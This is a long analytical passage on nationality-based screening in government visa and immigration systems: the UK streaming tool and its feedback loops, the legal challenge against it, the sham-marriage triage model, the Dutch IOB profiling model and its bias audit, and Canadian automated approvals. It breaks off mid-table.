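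Applicants rated red were 14 times as likely to be refused as those rated green. Red applications made up 27% of all applications and about 74% of refusals. The UK Human Rights Blog gives a success rate of about 99.5% for green applications, but Bolt's figure is 96.36%.

Croydon's managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, such as granting a red application or refusing a green one, but had to review decisions that agreed with it only as part of general quality checks. An official who refused a red applicant could therefore expect less questioning than one who granted the visa. In those two months, officials made more than 3,600 visit visa decisions that went against a red or green rating, and Croydon had five managers to review them.

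### The legal exception and the nationality list

The Home Office needed a legal exception for the nationality list, because rating someone red for their nationality is direct discrimination. Schedule 3 to the *Equality Act 2010* provides one for a minister acting personally and for anyone acting in accordance with a minister's authorisation, so officials are protected only while they follow that authorisation. The exception does not cover certain immigration powers of arrest, entry and search.

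Ministers had used authorisations of this kind for border control and removals since 2004, under the older Race Relations Act. In February 2011 the government extended the approach to visa staff abroad. The minister said in a statement that the choice of nationalities would be based on statistics and intelligence, and that the border agency would review the choice every quarter (Parallel Parliament, 2011).

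The authorisation, the Home Office's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance...) Authorisation* (2011), allowed staff to give an application "a more rigorous examination" because of the applicant's nationality. The minister had to personally approve the list of nationalities, and each had to meet one of three tests. The main one added together visa refusals, other adverse decisions and breaches of immigration law by people of that nationality. In at least one of the previous three months, the total had to exceed both 150 and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted. The other two tests were specific intelligence that a significant number of nationals had broken or would break the rules, and a sudden trend that exceeded the same limits in less than a month.

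A refusal raises this ratio in two ways, by adding an adverse event and by reducing the number of people admitted. If every visa holder travels once and nobody breaks any rule, a nationality exceeds 50 per 1,000 once officials refuse about 4.8% of its applicants. Croydon refused about 19% of all visit applications in early 2017. A different authorisation was in force by then, but the comparison gives an idea of how low the 2011 limit was.

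A new authorisation replaced that one in February 2015, the year the streaming tool came into use. The minister's statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015), again referred to statistical and intelligence-based evidence and extended the power to casework inside the UK. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that refused visas still counted among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on the list.

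The legal argument for the exception is that evidence about a nationality can justify looking more closely at its members. The tool did not take into account how strong that evidence was. Under a test like the one from 2011, a nationality that narrowly exceeded the limit in one bad month and another that exceeded it tenfold all year would both be a "yes" in the decision tree and receive a red rating. An automatic red rating also removes a choice that the 2011 text leaves to officials. The text says that an application "may" receive closer examination because of nationality, so an official can decide that a particular applicant does not need it.

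The wording also limits what officials may do with the rating. The 2011 authorisation let officers refuse or cancel a person's leave to enter before they reached the UK because of their nationality. For visa applications, it allowed only closer examination on that basis. Staff at Croydon could lawfully make an extra call to a listed applicant's employer, but it would be much harder to defend doubting the employer's answers because of the applicant's nationality.

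### The feedback loop

The earlier example of overstayers showed that uneven checks can make one nationality look riskier than another when both break the rules equally often. If the records are also used to choose whom to check, the error can persist. In an invented example, 5% of visitors from each of two nationalities, A and B, break the terms of their visas. A has a red rating and B a green one, perhaps because of a single bad month long ago. Checks catch 80% of the breaches by A's nationals and 20% of those by B's, so the records show breach rates of 4% and 1%, which appear to justify the ratings.

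The ratings can even survive large changes in behaviour. Suppose the office rates a nationality red when its recorded rate is above 2%, and the true rates then change:

| | Nationality A (red) | Nationality B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breaches caught | 80% | 20% |
| True rate at first | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded rate at first | 4% | 1% |
| True rate later | 3% | 9% |
| Recorded rate later | 2.4% | 1.8% |

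B's nationals now break the rules three times as often as A's, but neither rating changes. A would keep its red rating until its true rate fell to 2.5%, and B would not be rated red until its true rate rose above 10%.

Counting refusals creates a second feedback loop, which can run without any breaches. Suppose officials would refuse 4% of applicants from either country if they saw no rating, but refuse 10% from A because it is rated red. Under the 2011 formula, A has about 111 refusals for every 1,000 people admitted, and B has about 42. With enough applicants, A stays on the list and B stays off it, even though their applications are equally good.

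Equally thorough checks on random samples from both countries would expose the first loop. The second is easier to prevent, because the agency can stop counting its own refusals as evidence.

Officials' refusals went into the statistics that supported the secret list of nationalities, and the list determined later ratings. The UK Human Rights Blog compares the streaming tool to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, though this feedback loop did not need a program that learns. The Dutch visa profiles raise a similar feedback problem. Outsiders cannot tell how strong the British loop was without the list and the refusal rates for each nationality over time.

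### The court challenge

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, brought the case with Foxglove, a non-profit that challenges harmful uses of technology. They filed for judicial review in June 2020 and asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*).

The claimants' main arguments, as summarised by Monckton Chambers, were that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race by using nationality, that it was irrational because refusals caused by the list helped to justify keeping nationalities on it, and that it encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The claimants also said that the Home Office had failed to carry out a required data protection assessment.

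The Home Office could rely on the exception if the ratings only led to closer examination. Confirmation bias mattered to the discrimination argument because, if the ratings made officials more willing to refuse, the claimants could say that the department had gone beyond what the minister had authorised.

EIN, an immigration law information service, reported that JCWI also compared the tool to the Prague Airport case of 2004. In that case the House of Lords found that British immigration officers had treated Roma travellers less favourably than others on racial grounds. The case shows how screening can discriminate before anyone reaches Britain, but the claimants in 2020 still had to deal with an authorisation that expressly allowed some differences by nationality.

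When the case began, the Home Office said it complied fully with the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Immigrants’ rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm*. Its main defence, recorded in the Digital Freedom Fund's account of the case, was that the tool only sorted applications and human caseworkers made the decisions. The fund helped pay for the challenge.

Some of Bolt's figures support the Home Office. Officials at Croydon granted almost half of the red visit applications, so they did not simply follow the rating. In settlement cases, where people apply to live in the UK, they granted 72% of red applications and 62.5% of amber ones, the opposite of what the colours would suggest. The large gap in grant rates between red and green visit applications does not prove that the ratings influenced officials. A tool that accurately picked out weak applications would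 produce the same gap, and so would closer checks that found more real problems. A proper test would give officials identical files with different ratings.

The way the offices worked is better evidence that the ratings influenced decisions. When Bolt's inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to justify them by pointing to the rating, though the same managers had said it was only an indicator. Inspectors also found that 13 of Croydon's notes on granted visas used nearly the same stock paragraph, which included the words "Streamed Green" and nothing specific to the applicant. Officials also had little time, and in November 2016 those in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day each, or just over three minutes per decision. Years later, one manager told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

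Bolt concluded that there was a risk of the tool becoming a "de facto decision-making tool", though the claimants cited him as saying that it already had. He was particularly concerned that officials might grant green applications too quickly. This is a different concern from unfair refusals, but it involves the same mechanism. Bolt recommended that the quality checks take account of confirmation bias. The Home Office accepted three of his five recommendations in full and the other two in part.

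The case never reached a hearing. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process. In the letter, which Trendall quotes, they said that the Home Office would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but that the home secretary did not accept the allegations. Until the redesign was finished, officials would sort most applications by facts about the person, such as previous travel, and would not consider nationality. Some groups, including people eligible for an electronic visa waiver, would not be sorted at all. The Home Office aimed to finish by the end of October. It also promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system, and it invited the claimants to withdraw the case.

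The lawyers gave the low number of visa applications during the pandemic as a reason for acting then. They also said the department had already stopped using the tool for many types of application. By then, the tool covered visit visas and a few smaller routes, such as short-term study and domestic work.

The claimants got the suspension they had asked for. JCWI's legal policy director called the outcome the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system and said the Home Office had "effectively" conceded the claim, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. But no court ruled on the streaming tool, so other agencies have no judgment on whether an automatic red rating counts as "more rigorous examination", or on whether it is irrational for an agency to count its own refusals.

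### What replaced the tool

The Home Office first replaced the streaming tool with the August 2020 version of CARS, which counted four favourable attributes. On 30 October 2021, a little over a year after promising to leave nationality out, it brought back a nationality list under a new authorisation. It automated part of the process the following month.

Under the new list, a listed nationality no longer sends an applicant to the complex track unless the applicant also has the other traits in a profile. Under the old list, it led automatically to a red rating. Neal's inspectors examined 42 profiles that were active at the end of 2022. Of these, 41 sent applications to the complex track. They covered 21 nationalities, and none relied on nationality alone. The one exception favoured applicants by sending four low-risk nationalities straight to the simpler track.

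The refusal statistics behind the list also now cover only refusals for false documents or deception, rather than every refused visa. This weakens the second feedback loop, because a refusal for low income no longer counts. The first loop can still operate, since officials who examine one nationality's documents more closely will probably find more forgeries.

Old evidence can also remain in use. Neal's inspectors found 13 profiles whose review dates had passed, some by more than a year, and another 13 with no next review date. The Home Office may have reviewed some of these without recording it. Managers also told inspectors that they hoped eventually to authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities through the Immigration Rules, the general rules for visas, instead of through a ministerial authorisation.

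The system is no longer temporary. The Home Office dropped "interim" from the title of *Complexity Application Routing Solution Visits* (2023) when new guidance took effect that April. A version for student visas followed in August 2023, and the two family versions followed in 2025. The nationality exception in the Equality Act was still in force in January 2026.

### The marriage triage tool

Another Home Office system leaves nationality out of its scoring criteria but still flags some nationalities much more often than others. It is used to detect sham marriages, which couples enter to get around immigration law. In 2021, the legal charity Public Law Project drew attention to the system in *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office*, using documents it had obtained through a freedom of information request.

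Unlike the streaming tool, the Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages was developed with machine learning. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021) reports that the Home Office introduced it in April 2019 and developed it from three years of marriage referrals. When a couple gives notice that they plan to marry, the registrar refers them to the Home Office if either partner's immigration status requires it. The tool then gives the couple a green or red light. A red light means further investigation, which can delay the wedding and may put a partner's right to stay in the UK at risk.

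The model uses eight criteria. The Home Office has disclosed three: the age difference between the partners, the number of trips they have taken together, and any unusual behaviour the registrar noticed. It has kept the other five secret on the grounds that organisers of sham marriages could use them to avoid detection.

The Home Office's equality assessment includes a graph of how often couples fail triage, by nationality. The rate was between 20% and 25% for couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner, about 15% for those with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian partner. The rates for Greek and Bulgarian nationals are based on fewer than 500 marriages each, while those for the other four nationalities are based on more than about 1,250 each.

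Published accounts differ on the role of nationality. The Bureau says that the tool uses nationality data, although nationality alone does not decide the result. According to expert evidence in the First-tier Tribunal case *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the equality assessment states that nationality is not one of the criteria. Both accounts may be true if nationality helps determine which couples enter triage but not how the model scores them.

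The assessment explained that the criteria were more likely to occur together in couples of the nationalities with high failure rates. It did not class this as indirect discrimination in itself. But equality law requires the Home Office to justify such a disparity. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told the tribunal that he knew of no justification.

Binns also explained how bias could have entered the model. Registrars might affect the data by referring some couples too readily or reading cultural differences as suspicious behaviour. Investigators might have looked harder at certain nationalities or at couples with large age gaps, and so found more shams among them. The model would then rate these couples as riskier, as happened with nationality A in the invented example.

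Accurate records would not necessarily solve the problem. A large age gap between spouses might indicate a sham marriage in most of the population but be normal in one minority. A model trained on everybody would then make more mistakes about that minority. Binns suggested that a separate model for the group might be more accurate, but the Home Office would have to use nationality to decide which model to apply.

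The graph cannot show which of these things happened, or whether sham marriages are more common among the nationalities with high rates. It counts the couples the tool flagged, but not how many of them investigators found to be shams. The Public Law Project also compared the flag rates with each nationality's share of the migrant population. This is weak evidence, because population figures do not show how many people of each nationality marry or how many of those marriages are genuine. The Project's own witness acknowledged that the figures did not directly address the question.

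A system that excludes nationality can still target poorly. The chief inspector's *Sham Marriage report* examined an earlier system that excluded it. In a pilot that began in January 2016, investigators found that a high proportion of the couples were genuine, which led the inspector to question the profiling.

The tribunal dismissed the Public Law Project's appeal in 2023, so the Home Office could keep the five criteria secret. The case was about freedom of information, and the tribunal did not decide whether the tool was lawful. It did accept that "there will be some indirect discrimination", according to the Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, and noted that the charity could challenge this through judicial review.

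On 16 February 2023 the charity sent the Home Office a formal letter, the first step towards such a case. It argued that the tool appeared to discriminate indirectly by nationality, and that the Home Office had not met its equality duty or been as open as data protection law requires. It also questioned whether an official reviewed every failed case. If officials did not, the charity said, the home secretary was unlawfully letting a model make a decision that the Immigration Act 2014 assigns to her.

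openDemocracy has since reported that the Home Office agreed to keep a "human in the loop". It also reported the charity's finding that marriages involving an Albanian were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those involving a Bangladeshi, the next most investigated nationality. Human review may catch individual mistakes after the tool flags a couple, but it does not change which couples the tool flags.

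## The Dutch visa classification model and its bias audit

The Dutch foreign ministry also sorts visa applications into three tracks, but it has told the public far more about its rules than the Home Office has. It calls the method *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (IOB), or information-supported decision-making, and runs it on software called the *Buitenlandse Zaken Analyse Omgeving* (BAO), the ministry's "analysis environment". Development began in 2015. *Information Supported Decision*, the system's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, gives 2017 as the start date. IOB covers short-stay visas for the Schengen area, the part of Europe without internal border checks. Officials wrote its rules by hand, and it uses no machine learning.

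### From application to track

According to *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023), a note from the Dutch foreign ministry to parliament, the software compares the applicant, and any sponsor or employer, with the ministry's own visa records and with lists from the immigration service, the border police, the labour inspectorate and the agency that handles returns. The ministry calls a match a "hit", which might be an overstay, an asylum claim or a forged document.

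The software also checks whether the application fits a profile, meaning a set of traits shared by a group of past applicants. It combines the results into a score and uses the score to assign the application to a fast, regular or intensive track. Records about the applicant personally always count for more than a profile. Most applications go to the fast track, and few go to the intensive track. Applicants with no records and no matching profile go to the regular track.

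A profile can use seven traits: purpose of travel, place of application, nationality, sex, age group, marital status and occupation. It must combine at least three, including at least one about the trip and one about the person. For example, a profile could consist of purpose of travel, nationality and sex, but not of nationality, sex and age group alone. According to a Ministry of Foreign Affairs factsheet for applicants (2023), each profile is based on at least 200 applications made by adults in the past five years.

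The cut-offs appear in the *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), an audit that the ministry commissioned from the Canadian company SigmaRed Technologies. Here the hit rate is the share of a group's past applications that produced a hit on the partner agencies' lists.

| Type of profile | Refusal rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | below 5% | below 0.25% |
| Opportunity | below 2.5% | 0.25% to 0.5% |
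| Risk | any | above 5% |
| Risk | above 16% | 1% to 5% |

The text layer of the scanned audit is missing its decimal points and percent signs, and the factsheet does not give the cut-offs, so the units in the table are an interpretation. They are consistent with the average hit rate of 0.63% for all nationalities except Yemeni that the foreign minister later gave parliament. A group that meets none of the four conditions gets no profile.

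A few hits can determine whether applicants match a risk profile. If officials refused 33 of a group's 200 past applications (16.5%) and three (1.5%) produced a hit, new applicants who share the group's traits will match a risk profile, although 197 of the earlier applications produced no hit. Chance alone could cause this, since a group of that size with the average underlying hit rate of 0.63% would still show three or more hits about 13% of the time.

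The model's target partly reflects the ministry's own past decisions. For a group with a hit rate between 1% and 5%, the refusal rate determines whether it gets a risk profile. The 16% threshold is not much higher than the overall refusal rate of 13% that members of parliament cited in 2023. The ministry applies the model's rules to new data every month, so one month's refusals can affect the next month's profiles. This could create the same kind of feedback loop as in the British streaming tool. SigmaRed describes the model as static because the rules themselves do not change. Each monthly run produces about 1,100 profiles, most of them opportunity profiles.

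### The data protection officer's warning

Under EU law, a public body's data protection officer works inside the organisation but supervises its use of personal data independently. On 12 March 2021, a week after the foreign ministry had adopted a data protection assessment of the BAO, the ministry's officer advised it to stop profiling visa applicants immediately. He found the legal basis for profiling poorly argued. He also regarded nationality as an indirect form of sensitive data, according to Kantoor Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), a memo by the government's lawyers. EU law forbids processing data that reveal race or ethnicity, with some exceptions.

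The ministry kept using the model. The public learned of the dispute in April 2023 from the newspaper NRC and a group of investigative journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Whistleblower reveals Netherlands’ use of secret and potentially illegal algorithm* quotes the officer telling the ministry to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly by nationality and treating them unequally as a result. The leaked documents gave examples of risk profiles: Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 applying from Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 applying as tourists. Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* reports the officer's finding that 17% of applications by Surinamese men went to the intensive track in 2022.

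In written answers to the lower house of parliament, the foreign minister said that the algorithm "is not discriminatory" (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt (beiden D66)*, 2023). He relied on outside advisers, who had found that the law allowed the ministry to use nationality, that weighty public interests required it and that it did not amount to discrimination. The ministry later also cited a ruling by the Court of Appeal in The Hague. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), the court had held that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if it is relevant to reaching the right decision on a visa. Whether nationality is relevant in this way is a factual question that lawyers cannot answer without data.

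In *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen*, a second opinion from a privacy consultancy, Terstegge and Hutter (2022) considered the profiling permissible if the ministry informed applicants better. But they could not tell without a statistical test whether the algorithm was biased, and called it fair only "provided" that no bias was found. They left the cut-offs to the ministry's expertise and examined only lightly whether nationality was a suitable indicator. When the minister said in June 2023 that the algorithm was not discriminatory, the ministry did not yet have a bias test that it accepted.

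### What SigmaRed measured

The ministry had first asked Rijks ICT Gilde, the government's own IT consultants, to test the model, but rejected their report. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024), a new foreign minister said this was because the consultants had studied the link between profiles and officers' decisions, when the ministry had asked about bias in the algorithm. The minister said they had also wrongly treated the fast track as a prediction of approval and the intensive track as a prediction of refusal. The ministry then hired SigmaRed, which delivered its report on 7 February 2024.

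SigmaRed received data on 2,470,413 applications from January 2019 to January 2024. For the bias tests, it kept only adults' applications that had been decided and matched a profile. It removed 5,779 undecided applications, about 0.5% of those left at that stage, so the tests covered little more than a million. Almost nobody on the regular track has a profile, so the tests mostly compared people with opportunity profiles and people with risk profiles. SigmaRed did use regular applications to compare processing times. The median was six days on the fast track, seven on the regular track and 13 on the intensive track.

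Its main measure starts with a ratio. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of two groups that fall into risk profiles, the disparate impact ratio is $r_A/r_B$. SigmaRed then divided this by the ratio of the groups' refusal rates, $q_A/q_B$:

$$\text{normalised ratio} = \frac{r_A/r_B}{q_A/q_B}$$

The audit accepted any result between 0.8 and 1.2 and excluded groups with 200 or fewer applications. It also compared the same groups in 2022 and 2023.

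For age, sex and marital status, both ratios were close to 1. For nationality, the mean disparate impact ratio was 4.135, with a standard deviation of 7.848. Dividing by refusal rates brought the mean close to 1 and the standard deviation down to 0.064. The only nationality SigmaRed reported outside the band was Yemeni. Yemenis made up 0.121% of applications and exceeded the upper limit by 14.92%, which puts their ratio at about 1.38. Yemeni women also fared worse than Yemeni men, with a ratio of 1.33.

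The figure of 4.135 needs some care because averages of ratios tend to run high. If one nationality has four times the risk share of another, comparing them in both directions gives ratios of 4 and 0.25, which average 2.1. The large standard deviation also suggests that a few nationalities had extreme ratios, but outsiders cannot see which ones because the released version blacks out most nationalities. SigmaRed itself wrote that the figures pointed to "pronounced varied biases against different national groups". Its summary omits that phrase and reports no disproportionate discrimination by age, marital status or gender. When the minister reported the result to the Tweede Kamer, she added nationality to that list, with Yemen as the exception.

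### Choosing the baseline

Dividing by past refusals tests only whether the model amplifies differences already in officials' decisions. This is a reasonable check on the code. But refusal rates are an input to the model, so the rules should produce risk profiles that roughly match them, whether or not the refusals were fair. If prejudice led officials to refuse one nationality four times as often as another, and the model then gave it four times as many risk profiles, the normalised ratio would be exactly 1. SigmaRed says that when the two rates match over time, "it shows that the algorithm is fair".

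The baseline can even hide harm that the model causes. Suppose two nationalities, A and B, submit equally good applications, but 40% of A's and 10% of B's match risk profiles. The disparate impact ratio is 4. If the tracks have no effect on decisions, officials refuse both nationalities at the same rate and the normalised ratio is also 4. In the worst case, the track alone would make officials refuse 33% of applications with a risk profile and 3.5% of the others, the rates that Lighthouse Reports gives for the intensive and low-risk tracks in March 2023. Officials would then refuse about 15.3% of A's applications and 6.5% of B's. The normalised ratio would drop to about 1.7, so the audit would show less bias when the tracks cause unequal refusals than when they have no effect.

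An auditor could instead compare how often each group gets extra checks, without using a baseline. That comes closest to the opening question in the Dutch human rights institute's framework, but it ignores real differences in risk. Hit rates depend less on visa officers' opinions, but they share the weaknesses of the British records, which reflect uneven checks and cannot show how refused applicants would have behaved. The best option would probably be for experienced officers to decide a random sample of applications again without seeing the track, so that it could not influence their decisions. This would be slow, and those officers might share their colleagues' prejudices.

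The Yemeni finding shows why this choice matters. The minister attributed it to hits, which SigmaRed's normalisation leaves out. Yemeni applications had a hit rate of 2.46%, about four times the average for other nationalities, so Yemenis would match risk profiles more often than their refusals alone would predict. This explanation is plausible, but it raises the question of what counts as a hit. The largest difference was in hits on a list of people who claimed asylum after receiving a short-stay visa, where the rate was 2.02% for Yemenis and 0.17% for everyone else. As in the British system, an asylum claim counts towards a worse profile.

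The minister also mixed up two results in her answer. She gave the Yemeni ratio as 0.52, but that figure measures the change between 2022 and 2023. The higher hit rate may explain why Yemenis had more risk profiles than their refusals would predict, but not why that relationship changed so much in a year. SigmaRed does not make clear which year it divided by which, so the change may have been in the Yemenis' favour.

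### False positives and the Californian band

SigmaRed excluded false positives from the audit, along with every other measure that compares a prediction with an outcome. It argued that the model only sorts applications by fixed criteria and predicts nothing, so there is "no concept of a wrong grouping".

This is correct in one sense, because the software applies its rules as written. But the ministry uses the profiles because past refusals and hits are supposed to show which new applications need more attention. An auditor could count the applications from each nationality that matched a risk profile but produced no hit, and compare the results.

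The ministry also assumed that a grouping can be wrong when it defended using nationality. According to Terstegge and Hutter, it had tested a version without nationality and found that risky applications wrongly ended up in opportunity profiles, and vice versa. If a grouping cannot be wrong, this test is not evidence, and the ministry loses an important part of its argument that nationality is necessary. SigmaRed was inconsistent too, because it recommended monitoring the model for "misclassifications". Its example was a nationality that keeps its opportunity profile after a crisis at home leads to more overstays, because the model averages over five years.

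SigmaRed also took its acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2 from a different setting, Californian guidelines on employee selection dating from October 1972. Such hiring rules compare the rates at which groups pass a test, without first dividing those rates by a measure of how the employer treated the groups in the past. If SigmaRed had applied the range to the raw ratios, the nationality average of 4.135 would have been far outside it. SigmaRed did not explain why it used a hiring standard to assess visa applications in Paramaribo.

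### Whether 0.868 is a causal effect

SigmaRed also tried to find out whether profiles influence decisions. It estimated that an opportunity profile, compared with a risk profile, raises the chance of a visa by 86.8 percentage points. If this were a causal effect, the ministry's claim that tracks do not affect outcomes would be badly wrong.

The method was inverse probability weighting. An analyst estimates each person's propensity, the probability that someone with the same traits would get an opportunity profile, and gives extra weight to people whose profile was unlikely for them. For example, a man who got a risk profile when most men like him got an opportunity profile counts for more, because his case shows what happens to similar people who get a risk profile. The method only works if enough people got a profile that was unlikely for them.

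The Dutch model should have very few comparable applicants across the two groups. SigmaRed estimated propensities from nationality, sex, age, marital status, place of application, purpose and occupation, the same seven traits that the ministry uses to make profiles. Two applicants who share all seven will almost always get the same profile in the same month. SigmaRed reported an AUC of 0.98 and took it as a sign that its propensities were accurate. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. If the score does describe the propensity model, it is a problem, because the two groups hardly overlap and the method has almost nobody to compare.

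The estimate also conflicts with the refusal rates on the intensive and low-risk tracks, which were only about 30 points apart in March 2023. With an effect of 87 points, officials would approve at most 13% of applicants if all of them had risk profiles, but they approved two thirds of those on the intensive track.

A calculation with almost no overlap can produce such a number by itself. The usual formula is

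$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{opportunity}}\frac{Y_i}{e_i} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{risk}}\frac{Y_i}{1-e_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ got a visa and $e_i$ is that person's propensity. If $e_i$ is close to 1 for everyone with an opportunity profile and close to 0 for everyone with a risk profile, both denominators are close to 1 and the weights do nothing. Suppose that 94% of people have opportunity profiles and officials approve 96.5% of them, and that officials approve 67% of the other 6%. The formula gives 0.94 × 0.965 − 0.06 × 0.67, or about 0.87. If the profiles had no effect and officials approved 95% of both groups, it would still give 0.84. SigmaRed did not publish enough of its working to show whether this happened, and the 94% is an assumption, but the figure of 0.868 is not good evidence of an effect of that size.

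SigmaRed drew inconsistent conclusions from the estimate. In its summary, it says that the correlation may have other causes and does not prove that profiles influence officers. Elsewhere in the report, it assumes that the model "doesn't play a causal role" and argues from this that the bias against Yemenis probably only delays them. It recommended an experiment that deliberately assigns a risk profile to some applications that officers would normally approve.

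### Whether sorting is a decision

The ministry's main defence is that an officer, not IOB, decides how to handle each application and whether to grant the visa. A refusal must cite one of the grounds in the Visa Code, the EU's rules on short-stay visas, and a profile or track is never one of them. The Algorithm Register describes the algorithm's impact as "minimal" because of this rule. The ministry adds that the intensive track can help applicants, because an officer may arrange an interview to obtain missing information instead of refusing straight away.

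The ministry tested part of this claim by giving officers identical files with different labels, which British officials never did. In Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Bias experiment* (2024), 42 officers each judged six fictional applications on paper, two for each track. The ministry dropped one application because everyone approved it. Officers approved 60% of the remaining applications with a fast label, 68% with a regular label and 61% with an intensive label. The differences were not statistically significant, and the ministry concluded that labels do not influence decisions.

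This is useful evidence that officers do not simply refuse applications labelled "intensive". But with about 70 decisions per label, the results are compatible with an intensive label lowering approvals by up to about 15 percentage points compared with a fast one, or raising them by up to about 17. The ministry had planned the sample to detect only a large effect. Officers were also told on the form that they could go with their first impression and need not spend long on each case, and they could not interview anyone or check documents.

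Those extra checks are the most likely way for a track to change the outcome. If officers look harder at one of two equally good applications, they are more likely to find a ground for refusing it. The refusal may be correct under the Visa Code, but the other application may have had the same weakness, unnoticed because nobody examined it closely. Terstegge and Hutter predicted that opportunity profiles would lead to relatively more approvals because officers would not examine those applications closely, and that risk profiles would lead to more refusals because of closer examination. The minister attached their report to his answers of June 2023, in which he told the Tweede Kamer that IOB had no influence on refusal rates.

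The trend since 2017 partly supports the ministry. The refusal rate on the intensive track fell from almost 56% to about 33%, which makes a feedback loop with ever more refusals unlikely. The decline doesn't rule out a stable loop, in which the same groups stay on the intensive track because officials keep refusing them more than 16% of the time.

Equality law also covers burdens short of a refusal, such as an extra interview or a wait of 13 days instead of six. These are easier to justify than a refusal, but the ministry still has to justify them.

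Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Terstegge and Hutter thought that it did not cover IOB, because an officer makes the decision. In December 2023, after their report, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having an officer make the final decision may therefore not be enough to keep IOB outside Article 22. That would depend on how strongly officers rely on the track when they decide how closely to examine an application, which neither the audit nor the label experiment measured.

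### The regulator and the model's status

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had spoken to the ministry's officer several times and requested documents before the story broke. In May 2023 it summoned the foreign minister to explain the model in person, and on 9 May sent further questions about legal basis, necessity and proportionality. In June the minister told parliament that the authority had not examined IOB itself. In September the authority's request was still open, and the ministry saw no reason to stop using IOB. The authority does not appear to have published a decision on the model since then.

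The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has pursued the general issue with the Dutch tax administration. In a letter of 8 August 2025, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, it urged the administration to plan a review of its automated selection tools, partly under Article 22. The visa model raises much the same question because it also selects people for closer examination.

In June 2025 an internal note from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) reported that a ministry-wide search had found no high-risk AI systems and one "impactful" algorithm, IOB. In the accompanying letter to parliament, the ministry said that the algorithm met all legal requirements. SigmaRed's audit cannot support that statement, because legal review was outside its scope. Testing for bias had been outside the scope of Terstegge and Hutter's legal opinion.

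In June 2026 the Algorithm Register still listed the model as in use. According to the entry, last changed in March 2025, the ministry has carried out a human rights impact assessment, but the field for the assessment is marked "to follow".

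## Canadian visa triage and US detention scoring

The British and Dutch tools sort visa applications but leave officials to approve or refuse them. Canada's immigration department lets software make part of the decision by approving an applicant's eligibility, but the software may never refuse anyone. In the US, officers use a score to help decide whom to detain while a deportation case is pending. Between 2014 and 2017, their agency cut back the scoring tool's favourable outputs until the tool could no longer recommend release. In both countries, the outputs the software may produce matter at least as much as the scoring.

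### Canada's automatic approvals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began automated triage with a pilot on online visitor visa applications from China, which its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* dates to 2018. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that the department had three such systems by 2020, including one for online applications from India. In January 2022, IRCC announced that it was extending the method to every visitor visa application made outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

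An applicant must be both eligible and admissible, and the software can decide only eligibility. To be eligible, an applicant mostly has to persuade the department that they can pay for the trip and will leave on time. Applicants can be inadmissible for reasons such as a criminal record or a security concern.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a public list of its tools, says the rules come from officers and advanced analytics. Analysts search past applications for combinations of facts associated with approval, and officers add rules from experience. The system therefore differs from CARS and the Dutch model, whose rules officials wrote by hand.

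If an application fits the rules for a routine case, the software approves eligibility, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) lists certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past 10 years as one example of a routine case. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity and passes them to officers. The government told parliament in June 2023 that an officer reviews and decides every one of these applications (openparliament.ca).

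The ban on automatic refusals is a hard constraint, so changing a threshold can alter how many people get automatic approval but cannot produce an automatic refusal. The department also says the system never recommends refusal, which is a stronger promise than leaving the final decision to an officer.

There are good reasons to treat approvals and refusals differently. An applicant who is wrongly refused loses the trip and may have to declare the refusal on later applications, while one whom the software wrongly approves loses nothing, and an officer still looks at the file. A refusal also needs reasons that concern the applicant, which a pattern in other people's applications does not supply.

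### The people left waiting

A ban on automatic refusals prevents one kind of discrimination, in which software turns someone down because of what similar people did. It does not ensure that equally good applicants have the same chance of automatic approval.

Suppose 10,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 9,000 in each group are eligible. Before using the software, officers wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants from each country. The software then approves 6,000 eligible people from country A and 2,000 from country B, because more of A's applicants have visited before. The officers don't change their standards.

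| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
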